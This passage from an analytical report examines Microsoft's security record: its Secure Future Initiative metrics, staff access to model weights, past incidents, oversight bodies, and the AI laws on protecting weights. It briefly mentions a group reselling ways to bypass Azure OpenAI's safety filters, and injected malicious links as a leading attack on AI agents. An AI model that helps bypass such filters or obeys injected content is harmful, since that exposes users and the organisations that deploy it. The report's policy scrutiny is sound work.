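Microsoft reports a lot of work on controlling staff access, much of which would hinder a malicious insider as well as an intruder. Engineers get administrator rights over engineering systems only when they need them, and all access to production systems has to come from locked-down devices. Code repositories require a minimum number of people to approve a change, a control close to the two-person rule that the Framework lacks for model weights. The access reviews are less impressive. By September 2024 Microsoft had begun checking every 180 days who has access to its engineering systems, so a person who changes jobs the day after a review could keep that access for almost six months unless something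 else removes it.

In the appendix to the September 2024 report, Microsoft gave a status for each of the 17 Board recommendations that it thought applied to it or to cloud companies generally. Smith had counted 16 in June. Microsoft marked two as complete and 13 as in progress. For the other two, on notifying victims, it wrote that it was "eager to collaborate".

The two recommendations Microsoft reports as complete are the first two on the Board's list. One asked Microsoft's leaders to publish a plan of reform with specific timelines, and the other asked them to consider giving new features lower priority. Microsoft can fairly claim to have completed the second, but its claim to have completed the first is doubtful. As evidence, it cites its executive summary and two pages on culture and governance, which describe committees, training and reviews but set no date for any of the 28 objectives.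 Perhaps it gave the dates to CISA in private, as Smith had suggested it might, but the Board had asked for a public plan. The clearest deadline in Microsoft's July 2026 announcement is 2029, by which the company aims to move its critical products to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. The Board did not make that move a condition of the plan.

### The remainder behind 99.97% and 98.7%

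According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the post that accompanied the July report, phishing-resistant login now protects 99.97% of "user/device pairs". This kind of login relies on something a user can't type into a fake website, such as a physical security key. A pair is one person on one device, so somebody with a laptop and a phone presumably counts twice.

The post doesn't give the number of pairs. If each of Microsoft's roughly 226,000 employees used two devices, there would be 452,000 pairs, and the remaining 0.03% would be about 136. These might belong to 136 different people, and strong login on an employee's laptop doesn't help much if an intruder can log in as her through her phone.

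Suppose an intruder tries pairs at random, and always succeeds when the login is weak and always fails when it is strong. If he tries 1,000 pairs, he has about a 26% chance of finding at least one weak one. At the 99.6% that Microsoft reported in November 2025, his chance would have been 98%. Assuming the two figures measure the same thing, the improvement since then is quite large, but an intruder who tries 10,000 pairs still has about a 95% chance of getting in.

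Assuming that attempts are random probably makes Microsoft look more secure than it is. Weak logins are likely to be concentrated where strong ones are hard to install, such as on old equipment or in newly acquired companies, and skilled attackers know to look there. However, Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had finished enforcing phishing-resistant login in its production environments. The exceptions should therefore be in the corporate network, where an intruder is further from production systems. Storm-0558 also started in the corporate network, through the account of an engineer from an acquired company.

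More importantly, the figure has little to do with how Microsoft was breached. Storm-0558 used a stolen token in 2021 and forged ones in 2023, skipping the login both times. It could still have stolen the State Department's email even if every device Microsoft owned had used phishing-resistant login.

The other headline figure, "cross-boundary credential isolation", is more relevant to the problem. Programs identify themselves to other programs with their own credentials, such as certificates. If a credential stored in a test environment also works in production, anyone who breaks into the test environment can use it to get into production. Isolation means that each credential works only on its own side of the boundary. Microsoft reported about 94% in April 2025, about 98% in November and 98.7% in July 2026.

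An intruder who gets into one environment usually collects whatever credentials are there. If the intruder collects 100 and the exceptions are evenly spread, the chance that at least one works in another environment is about 73%. At 94%, it would have been nearly certain. If Microsoft had 100,000 such credentials, a figure chosen only for illustration, 1,300 would still work across a boundary.

A credential that crosses a boundary may be useless to an intruder, because it leads to nothing interesting or doesn't work from the intruder's location. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it had restricted 4.4 million of its programs' identities to particular network locations. An attacker who must beat three controls of this kind at once has much poorer odds than the figures above suggest, though how much poorer depends on whether the controls fail independently. A stolen laptop already inside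 the right network, for example, may satisfy several of them together.

### What the percentages leave out

Microsoft explained in September 2024 that it measures compliance with a standard by building an inventory of everything the standard applies to, giving each item an owner and counting how many items comply. This is a sound method, but anything missing from the inventory, such as a forgotten server, doesn't lower the percentage. Microsoft tracked 97% of its production infrastructure centrally in April 2025 and more than 98% in November. It must have some way of estimating how much it doesn't track, but it doesn't say how. Forgotten systems matter because attackers often look for a foothold in legacy systems, as Microsoft wrote in the same report.

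The choice of measure can also change from one report to the next:

- For phishing-resistant login, the April 2025 figure was 92% of "employee productivity accounts". In Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the November post, it was 99.6% of "employees and devices". By July 2026 Microsoft was counting "user/device pairs". Part of the rise from 92% to 99.97% could come from counting different things.
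- In 2023 Microsoft planned to halve the time it takes to mitigate cloud vulnerabilities. Its 2025 updates gave a "success rate" instead, 73% in April and 72% in November, for dealing with vulnerabilities within a shortened time that they don't specify. Nobody could work out from these whether Microsoft met the original goal.
- In November 2025 network isolation that blocks build systems from fetching software directly from public sources was about 89% complete. In July 2026 Microsoft reported that engineering defaults stop 83% of build pipelines from reaching unapproved sources. Either these are different measures, or the inventory grew, or things got worse.

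Microsoft reports some of its largest figures without totals, so readers can't tell how much of the cleanup remains. It had shut down 1.4 million unused applications by July 2026 and removed 6.3 million tenants by April 2025. This was useful because intruders can hide in abandoned test accounts, but it also suggests how untidy the company's systems had become.

Microsoft's announcements also don't mention an audit of the figures by anyone outside the company. The July 2026 post recommends controls that are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". Constant automatic checks are better than a yearly audit at catching a recently changed setting, but Microsoft runs these checks itself, and an auditor could also ask whether the inventory is complete and why a measure changed. Smith told Congress in 2024 that an outside party would assess security progress for the directors when they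 set executive bonuses. Microsoft hasn't included that party's conclusions in any of its four announcements.

### Sceptics and Microsoft's defence

Microsoft's boldest claim for SFI is that it is the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a commentary on the technology site Thurrott, rejects this because Microsoft never stopped developing its main products for SFI, whereas it had to do so for its Trustworthy Computing programme 22 years earlier. The comparison is a good one because pausing development is a sacrifice that outsiders can see. The commentary still describes Microsoft as apparently sincere about doing better.

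Microsoft bases the claim on work equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers, which would be about a third of the 100,000 or more engineers, product managers and designers it employs. It gave this figure in September 2024. In April 2025 it reported 34,000 engineers working for 11 months "since inception", although the initiative had begun 17 months earlier, so it may have repeated the old number. Either way, the figure measures how much work Microsoft did, which is a poor guide to what that work achieved.

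Other outside readers were more positive. Practical 365, a site for people who run Microsoft's products, praised Microsoft's reported cuts in access privileges, since attackers can't take over accounts that don't exist. TechTarget covered the reaction to the first report in *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*.

In its defence, Microsoft argued in *Securing our future* (2024) that consistent progress matters more than "perfection", and wrote in July 2026 that each measure leaves attackers with fewer workable routes. The arithmetic above supports this. No company of that size secures every account, and going from 99.6% to 99.97% is still a large improvement.

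Microsoft also publishes unflattering figures. It reported that 72% of services followed its logging standard, that its success rate on vulnerabilities had fallen by a point, and that its effort to reduce the number of highly privileged applications was 78% complete. A company that wanted only good publicity would have left these out, so they are some reason to believe the better figures too, at least as honest results on the measures Microsoft chose.

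Microsoft also acknowledged in September 2024 that developers tend to work around security rules that slow them down, and said each standard should therefore make their work faster as well as safer. Chik gave a related reason why Microsoft had only just cut the lifetime of access tokens to seven days, saying that it is hard to balance security against productivity. These explanations are a more believable account of the company's old habits than the "embedded security culture" of the 2023 email.

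### AI models in the SFI reports

Microsoft's accounts of SFI often mention AI, but hardly ever as something that could be stolen. The September 2024 report mentions a deputy security chief for artificial intelligence, but not model weights, AI research environments or staff access to models. The announcements of the three later reports don't mention these subjects either, and none of the 29 rows in the documentation covers them.

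Microsoft does discuss AI as a product, a weapon and a tool. In April 2025 it reported that its AI development now includes security and safety reviews, led by a dedicated internal organisation. These reviews could cover who has access to a model, but Microsoft doesn't say that they do. Its newer guidance for customers concerns AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) and how outsiders trick them. In July 2026 it described a system of AI agents that searches its cloud services for combinations of weaknesses, and said that its engineers had confirmed more than 90% of the findings.

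SFI's general rules may still protect the weights. Least-privilege access, locked-down devices and keeping logs for two years would all make theft harder, and the people who train models at Microsoft presumably log in through the same systems as everyone else. But many of the objectives apply to "production" infrastructure, meaning the systems that run live services. A model spends its first months in research and training clusters, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it counts these as production. If it doesn't count them, several of the objectives could fail to cover the weights of an unreleased model, even though every percentage in the report is accurate.

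Even where the rules apply, Microsoft wrote some of them for purposes other than protecting model weights. Its scanners look for passwords and keys that staff have left in code, and aren't designed to detect large files of model weights. The approval rule for code covers changes, so a researcher who only copies a file doesn't need approval under it. Microsoft could resolve much of this uncertainty by adding a row to its table that gives the share of systems holding frontier model weights that meet SFI's standards for access and logging.

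## Security failures at Microsoft outside the Board's review

Microsoft has had other security failures besides the theft of its signing key. Outsiders can learn more about staff access from two of them than from the Board's report, and one of those two began with the company's own AI researchers. Nobody has reported the theft of a Microsoft model's weights in any of these cases, so they are relevant to the Framework only as evidence of how Microsoft handles access in general.

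### The storage link that AI researchers published

In July 2020 researchers in Microsoft's AI division put a link in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The link let visitors download free image-recognition models from an Azure storage account, but it also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files in that account, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The files included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

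The researchers had used a shared access signature (SAS) token, which is a web address with a signed permission built into it. Its creator chooses which files it opens, what visitors may do with them and when it expires. This link opened the whole account and let visitors read, change and delete files. It was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October somebody extended it to October 2051. Microsoft advises customers to let such links last an hour or less.

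The extension is the most revealing detail because the expiry date was a working control until somebody overrode it. Perhaps people had complained that their downloads had stopped. Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer signing keys for a similar reason, to keep a service running.

An administrator would have had trouble noticing the token. The creator's browser generates this kind of token, so Azure keeps no record of it, and the storage account still looks private. A careless researcher was therefore able to open the entire account to the public without getting approval or bypassing any control.

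Because the access included permission to change files, an intruder could also have replaced the image models with versions that carried malicious code, and people who trusted Microsoft's repository would have run it. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reports that anyone did this.

Wiz told Microsoft about the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later, while it was also investigating how Storm-0558 was reading government email. Both companies published their accounts that September. Microsoft (2023) wrote that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It described the files as two former employees' workstation profiles and their messages with colleagues, but did not mention the passwords, the keys or the permission to overwrite files. The passwords may have been useless by then, since their owners had left, but Microsoft did not say so.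 Wiz sells tools that find such links, so it has a reason to make the case sound serious, but its figures are specific and Microsoft did not dispute them in its post.

Microsoft's post says the company regularly scans its public repositories for leaked credentials. It admits that the scanner had found this link, but the system wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause. In 2022, the company might truthfully have told a customer that it scanned for leaked credentials, but that answer would not have shown whether the scans worked.

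Neither company says whether anyone else used the link in the three years it was public. Azure logs SAS token use only if the storage account's owner turns logging on, and by default it keeps more general usage figures for up to 93 days.

The files were not frontier models, and the researchers meant to give the image models away. But protecting model weights involves the same kind of staff, storage and large files. At one byte per parameter, 38 terabytes would hold about 39 copies of MAI-Thinking-1.

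Trend Micro, another security company, later reported more over-permissive SAS tokens to Microsoft. Microsoft advises anyone who finds one to report it without using it to look at other people's data. This protects privacy, but it also means fewer outsiders will be able to say how much data such a token exposed.

### Engineers in China and their escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, but much of Microsoft's technical workforce is in India, China and the European Union. Microsoft therefore had staffing companies hire "digital escorts" in the United States, who held security clearances and typed on the engineers' behalf.

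An engineer abroad would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall or installing a fix. The escort would copy the engineer's commands into the government's system with little review. Many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to judge the commands. One told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

The design was close to a two-person rule, because the engineer could do nothing without the escort. But it needed someone with both the engineers' skill and the escorts' clearance.

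Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts were trained to protect sensitive data, and that an internal review process called Lockbox checked requests for safety. It also said that its staff followed US government requirements. These statements may all be accurate, but the lack of direct access is a weak assurance if escorts run workers' commands without being able to evaluate them.

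ProPublica described a danger but no known theft, and nobody has publicly identified an engineer who abused the arrangement. Most of the engineers were presumably just fixing servers. China is a particular concern because its laws, experts told ProPublica, give officials there broad authority to collect data.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department within days of the first report, and hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would look into the practice. It later confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, another of its government clouds. The company declined to say whether it would keep using escorts or whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work.

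Microsoft repeatedly said that it had disclosed its use of China-based engineers to the government. ProPublica then obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department and found no mention of China-based operations or foreign engineers. Microsoft declined to comment on the omissions. According to ProPublica, the arrangement had run for about a decade without Pentagon officials noticing. The Pentagon opened an investigation, and in September 2025 it barred its cloud suppliers from using staff based in China.

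This case is the most useful one for interpreting the Framework. A security plan for the Pentagon is longer and more formal than one page on model security, and its readers could ask questions. Microsoft could still leave out the fact they would most have wanted to know, possibly without writing anything false. The Framework's sentence on restricted access omits which countries the people with access to the weights work in, whether any are contractors, and who supervises them.

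### Midnight Blizzard in Microsoft's email and source code

Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been reading some of its corporate email. The group got in during late November 2023 by guessing the password of an old test account with no second login step. It used that account to reach an application that had far more access to the corporate network than a test needed. The group read the mail of some senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal teams, apparently looking at first for what Microsoft knew about the group.

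Microsoft's own security team detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later. This was better than in 2023, when a customer had to alert the company, but the group still had access for about six weeks.

In March Microsoft added that the group had used secrets found in the stolen emails to get into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the group had compromised Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems. It did not publish a list of the repositories.

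Source code is the closest thing to model weights that outsiders are known to have accessed at Microsoft. Both are files that the company wants to keep secret and many employees need for their work, and copying them leaves the originals intact. The group reached the code in steps, each of which relied on access or secrets that someone had left unsecured. Better protection for the repositories would have helped, as would deleting a forgotten test account. Under SFI, Microsoft has since removed millions of unused tenants and applications.

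### A second missing check in Entra

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a flaw in the Entra login system. He reported it on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it within days. Microsoft disclosed the flaw in early September, and Mollema explained it publicly later that month.

Microsoft's own services used an undocumented kind of token to act on behalf of users. An old programming interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which organisation they came from, so a token from one customer's tenant could have worked in another's. Mollema concluded that he could have acted as an administrator in almost any organisation that used Entra.

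As in 2023, Microsoft's software accepted a token without checking its scope, and a single flaw exposed the data of a great many customers at once.

Exploiting this flaw did not require a stolen key, as Storm-0558's intrusion had, so it was potentially the more dangerous of the two. But a researcher found it and reported it privately, and Microsoft says it saw no sign that anyone had abused it. Mollema pointed out that an intruder could have read much of a customer's directory without leaving a trace in that customer's logs, so only Microsoft's internal records can support the company's statement.

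An old interface like this one is the kind of gap that Microsoft's percentage for checked Entra tokens could hide.

### Attacks on customers' servers and customers' keys

The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 got more attention than most of these cases, but they reveal less about access inside Microsoft because the attackers broke into copies of the software that customers ran on their own servers. Microsoft's cloud version was not affected. ProPublica reported that, by Microsoft's analysis, Chinese hackers were exploiting the weaknesses as early as 7 July. Microsoft released a patch the next day, but the hackers found a way round it, and Microsoft had to issue emergency fixes later in the month.

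Microsoft failed to fully fix the flaws, although it had about two months to work on them after a researcher demonstrated them at a hacking contest in May. ProPublica reported that a team in China had helped maintain this version of SharePoint for years. No public evidence links the team to the attacks.

In the other case, Microsoft was arguably a victim along with its customers. A group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected login keys that customers had exposed, used them to get into the Azure OpenAI service, and resold the access along with ways to bypass its safety filters. Buyers used the service to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued in December 2024, took control of a website the group used, and named four of the alleged members in February 2025.

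The group stole access to AI models, not the models themselves. The images came from computers that Microsoft ran, so it could cancel the stolen keys and close the accounts. Those steps would not stop someone who had copied the weights. The case does show that there is a market for AI models without safeguards, which gives thieves a motive to try to steal the weights.

### Cases from 2026

The known 2026 failures involving Microsoft's AI were in its products. In February, Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let Copilot, its office assistant, summarise emails that customers had marked as confidential, despite rules they had set to prevent it. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to messages they weren't already entitled to see. That makes the harm small, but the software again failed to apply a correct rule.

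Attackers also target AI systems that customers run on Azure. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* reports that, in 90 days of Microsoft's records, malicious links that attackers inserted into the output of models and tools made up 52% of observed attack activity, and abuse of identities and credentials made up 10%. These figures don't measure how often the attacks succeeded.

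### "Too much standing access"

Those Azure figures come from Microsoft's Digital Defense Report, a yearly survey of cyberattacks. The 2026 edition covers July 2025 to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026) and is meant for people who run security at other organisations. In a passage that reads like a confession, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*, the company wrote that the core failure is "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". Standing access is permission that stays in place when its holder isn't using it, and just-in-time access is supposed to replace it.

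It isn't clear whose systems the remark describes. Just before it, Microsoft wrote "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI", so the speakers break into systems for a living. They are probably Microsoft's Red Team, whose observations appear repeatedly in the summary of the report that Microsoft (2026) published for security chiefs in November. The meaning of "there" is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine places the remark after a discussion of AI agents in businesses and identity controls. Mondaq's commentary treats the report's findings on agents with too much access as a problem for any organisation that deploys them. In its own list of takeaways, Microsoft (2026) describes unnecessary privileges and persistent access as weaknesses that attackers consistently use, but doesn't say whose systems have them.

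The remark most likely describes organisations in general that have given AI agents access to their systems, and quoting it as an admission about Microsoft's model weights would be wrong. It may also apply to Microsoft, because a company's red team normally spends much of its time attacking the company's own systems.

The remark does fit Microsoft's history. The storage link was valid until 2051, the test account still provided a path into the corporate network, and services accepted a signing key two years after its planned retirement. In each case, someone had a reason to grant the access, and nobody revoked it when that reason no longer applied.

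### Failures before and during the Secure Future Initiative

It would be unfair to blame SFI for failures that predate its launch in November 2023. Identifying those failures is hard because a weakness can exist long before anyone discovers it.

| Case | When the weakness arose | Who found it | Relation to SFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage link | July 2020 | Wiz, June 2023 | Before |
| Digital escorts | About a decade before 2025 | ProPublica, July 2025 | Began before, continued during |
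| Midnight Blizzard | Before the intrusion of November 2023 | Microsoft, January 2024 | Old weakness, intrusion weeks after the launch |
| Entra flaw | Unknown, in an old interface | Mollema, July 2025 | Found during |
| SharePoint | Flaws older, incomplete patch in July 2025 | Outside researchers | Patch failed during |
| Resold AI access | 2024 | Microsoft, 2024 | During, mostly through customers' exposed keys |
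| Copilot and confidential email | Early 2026 | Confirmed by Microsoft, February 2026 | During |

The Midnight Blizzard intrusion is almost no evidence of whether SFI works, since no programme could fix a company of that size in three weeks. The Entra flaw is ambiguous evidence. A programme to clean up old systems should uncover old flaws, and Microsoft deserves credit for repairing this one quickly. But an outsider found it twenty months after SFI began, in the login system that had been at the centre of the 2023 intrusion.

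The escorts are the hardest case for Microsoft to explain, because the company designed and paid for the arrangement itself. During those same twenty months, Microsoft was reporting progress on restricting access to its production systems. It changed the arrangement only after journalists wrote about it.

### What a list of incidents can prove

A list of security failures can't show that Microsoft is less secure than its competitors. The company sells to a large share of the world's governments and businesses, so more people attack it. In Microsoft's 2026 figures, government bodies received 27% of attacks and the IT industry, which includes Microsoft, received 17%. Researchers also examine popular products more closely, because finding a flaw in Entra, Microsoft's login system, helps their careers more than finding one in an obscure system.

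Companies also disclose their failures unevenly. Outsiders brought at least four of the seven cases to light, so a company that gets less outside attention could have the same problems and a cleaner record. Successful defences are much harder to see. Microsoft reports blocking about 4.7 million new malware files a day, but outsiders cannot tell how many would have done damage.

Counts of software flaws also depend on how hard a company looks for them, so a company that searches less can appear more secure. The security company BeyondTrust counted 1,273 Microsoft vulnerabilities in its latest annual report, down 6% on the year before, while the number of critical ones doubled, according to Sivesind (2026), in *2026 Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report*. In September 2026 alone, Microsoft released fixes for more than 960, a record that Trent (2026), in *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, attributed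 largely to the company's use of AI to find its own flaws. The two counts may not match exactly, but Microsoft's software surely didn't get that much worse in a few months. Microsoft found more flaws because it searched harder.

The most serious gap for the Framework is that the table includes no case of a malicious insider. An outside researcher can find a bad link or a missing check, but not an employee who copied a file with a valid login. Only the employer is likely to know, and it has strong reasons to handle the matter quietly. The table might therefore look the same even if Microsoft had dismissed a researcher in 2025 for copying weights.

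Individual cases are better evidence than the total, because one failure is enough to show that a control can exist and still not work. Microsoft's scanner for leaked credentials and its use of a second person at the keyboard for foreign engineers were two such controls, though both would have looked reassuring in a policy document.

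## Who can check Microsoft's statements from outside

Outsiders learned of many of Microsoft's failures from people who weren't responsible for checking the company, such as a customer reading its own logs, a journalist or a security researcher. Such people can find an exposed link or a forged token, but they can't demand a list of the staff who can copy a model. A few official bodies and auditors could ask for one, at least in principle.

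### The end of the Board

The Board came closest to having that sort of access, and it no longer has any members. In January 2025, as Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security removed everyone from its advisory committees. The acting secretary's memo gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as a reason, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The department dismissed the members of its AI Safety and Security Board at the same time, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). That was a smaller loss for outside checks on Microsoft, because Nadella was a member.

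The Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies, when its members were dismissed, so the dismissals didn't cut short an inquiry into Microsoft. They did remove the people best placed to check whether Microsoft had kept its promises, although the Board had never regularly followed up on its recommendations. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025), who helped create the Board as a White House official and later sat on it, suggests that its staff follow up between reviews. Staff at the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, already track recommendations this way.

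When Greene wrote in September 2025, the administration had appointed no new members, though it had kept the executive order that set up the Board. Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that Senator Mark Warner and other lawmakers have urged the department to bring the Board back. Mark Green, the Republican who then chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, defended the dismissals and said the new leadership should decide the Board's future. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) complained on 20 November 2026 that there was still nobody to examine an Outlook outage that had lasted nearly a day. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem, and the public had to trust that explanation.

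Two days earlier, a Republican and a Democrat in the House had introduced a bill to create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. The board would look for the root causes of major incidents and recommend remedies, but could not regulate or punish, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The bill would place it inside CISA. Greene calls the old Board's perceived closeness to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design, because companies dealing with Salt Typhoon worried that CISA would pass on what they told it during the emergency. He would also give a future board limited power to compel cooperation, which the old one lacked.

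The proposed board's name suggests it could investigate the theft of an AI model, but boards like this investigate only known incidents. Microsoft would first have to notice that somebody had copied the weights and tell someone, so the board would not help find out who has access today.

### The yearly review that CISA was to publish

A routine check would be a better way to answer that question, and the Board had proposed one, a yearly CISA review of the major cloud companies.

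The government seemed willing at first to check cloud companies' security. The Department of Homeland Security's press release on the Cyber Safety Review Board's report, which beSpacific reposted, announced that CISA would convene the major cloud companies to develop practices in line with the Board's recommendations. In its May 2024 article *Cyber safety board report directs CISA to verify cloud security best practices*, Inside Cybersecurity expected CISA to start verifying compliance annually.

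CISA does not appear to have published any results since. It may have questioned the companies privately. If so, customers would not have seen the answers, and a company could have refused to reply without embarrassment.

CISA has also become less able to do the work. It has had no permanent head since January 2025, according to Rosenzweig. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) describes mass layoffs there since the same month. Public discussions of the White House's task force on the cybersecurity risks of AI left out CISA, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

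The Atlantic Council also found that cloud companies still don't fully disclose flaws that require no action from customers, despite the Board's recommendation. The missing scope check in Microsoft's mail software was such a flaw, since customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would publish the critical flaws of this kind, but each company decides which ones are critical.

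A published review would have been valuable for judging Microsoft's login systems. CISA could have asked whether the company now records every token it issues, which Microsoft's progress reports leave unclear. The review would have been less useful for AI models, because the practices the Cyber Safety Review Board listed concern keys and tokens. However, the Board also told CISA to ask about "other applicable security practices", so CISA would not have needed new authority to ask who can copy model weights.

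### Congress and the government's model testers

Members of Congress have continued to ask other agencies to act. In September 2025 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence". He complained that Windows still supported a 1980s encryption method that had helped hackers attack the hospital company Ascension. Microsoft replied that the method accounted for a tiny share of its traffic and that the company was phasing it out. The FTC doesn't seem to have announced any result, and Wyden's request did not concern AI models.

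Congress can also investigate, and its committees can issue subpoenas. Lying to a committee in an investigation is a federal crime, which is one reason to give Smith's answers at the 2024 hearing more weight than a blog post.

After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, among many other targets. A committee could ask Microsoft how many people can download the weights of MAI-Base-2 and get an answer within weeks. But it might not think to ask, since politicians have usually been more interested in breaches that have already happened.

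The federal centre that tests AI models before release doesn't check who can copy them, and its work has become harder to follow. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

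### What the certificates cover

In the Framework, Microsoft refers to a catalogue of standards its products are certified against, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. Its report to the OECD also cites ISO/IEC 27017, on cloud security, and two standards on handling software flaws. Certificates are better evidence than a company's own assurance because an outside firm has looked at records and interviewed staff, but their value depends on what the firm looked at.

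ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. A company chooses which part of its business to certify, then explains which of the standard's 93 controls apply and why it left out the rest. An accredited firm checks that the company does what it described. The certificate lasts three years, and the firm makes shorter checks during that time.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report, although people often call it a certificate. The company's managers write a description of the system, and an accounting firm checks the controls in it against set criteria. Every report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to include other subjects, such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given day. A Type 2 report is more useful because it also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

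Microsoft therefore sets the scope in both cases. This is normal, since no auditor could examine a company that size all at once. But it means Microsoft can truthfully cite an audit that covered only part of the company.

Neither standard has a rule specifically about model weights. If the weights are on a system within the scope, an auditor who checks a sample of access permissions might come across them. Microsoft writes in the Framework that its "products" have certificates, and a model still in training isn't a product. Customers could check more than the public can, because Microsoft shares its SOC 2 reports with them. They could read the system description to see whether it includes the clusters on which Microsoft AI trains its models.

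ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing the effects of its systems. A company could meet it without anyone testing its defences by trying to steal a model.

The events of 2023 show the risk of relying on certificates. Microsoft's business cloud had held ISO 27001 and SOC 2 for years while the company's services still accepted the 2016 signing key. The consumer login system may have fallen outside the audits of business products. The Board gave a more general explanation, quoted by Federal News Network, that government security requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management". If a standard doesn't require such practices, a company can pass the audit without following them.

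For the same reason, the Board wanted FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, to re-examine old approvals and hold special reviews with government security experts. Customers don't always check thoroughly either. *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that four federal agencies, including the State Department, varied in how well they made sure that contractors followed three key cloud security practices. Audits like this cover the data that agencies put in the cloud, not the supplier's own models.

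### What the AI laws require

The laws Microsoft cites in its 2026 Framework are the first of these checks written with model weights in mind. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest. Companies can show that they comply with it by following a Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
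| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Presumed to be covered above 10^25 operations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for stolen weights |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

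California's main duties, like New York's, also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which Microsoft easily exceeds.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law therefore covers insiders, but it sets no standard for these practices, so a developer could describe weak ones honestly and still comply. Microsoft's one page on security probably satisfies this part of the law.

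Reporting requirements are weaker than the table suggests. In California, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a researcher copied MAI-Base-2 and sold it to a competitor, Microsoft would not have to tell the state under this rule, and it might not have to tell anyone else in the United States either.

The law's whistleblower protections also cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. A storage engineer who notices that hundreds of people can download a model's weights may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

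New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat offenders. It lacks California's special protections for AI whistleblowers. Neither state requires an outside audit of a developer's security.

The European Code goes much further on access. Microsoft signed it in 2025. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and protect a model throughout its life rather than only from release. For unreleased weights, the Code's list of measures includes:

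- keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- authorising only the people and software that need access, and auditing the permissions at least every six months;
- limiting the number of people who can reach the weights except through hardened interfaces;
- running background checks on employees and contractors who have access or could get it.

A signatory may use other measures that achieve the same purpose. Even so, by signing the Code, Microsoft has committed to more specific controls on staff than it describes in its own Framework. Signatories also promise to report stolen weights to the European Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of the theft, even if nobody has been hurt. They promise not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns with the authorities.

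The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The Decoder placed MAI-Thinking-1 roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, so Microsoft could perhaps have argued that its model was exempt. The exemption is sensible, but it lets a developer decide whether its own model qualifies by comparing benchmark scores.

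### Whether Microsoft's models are covered

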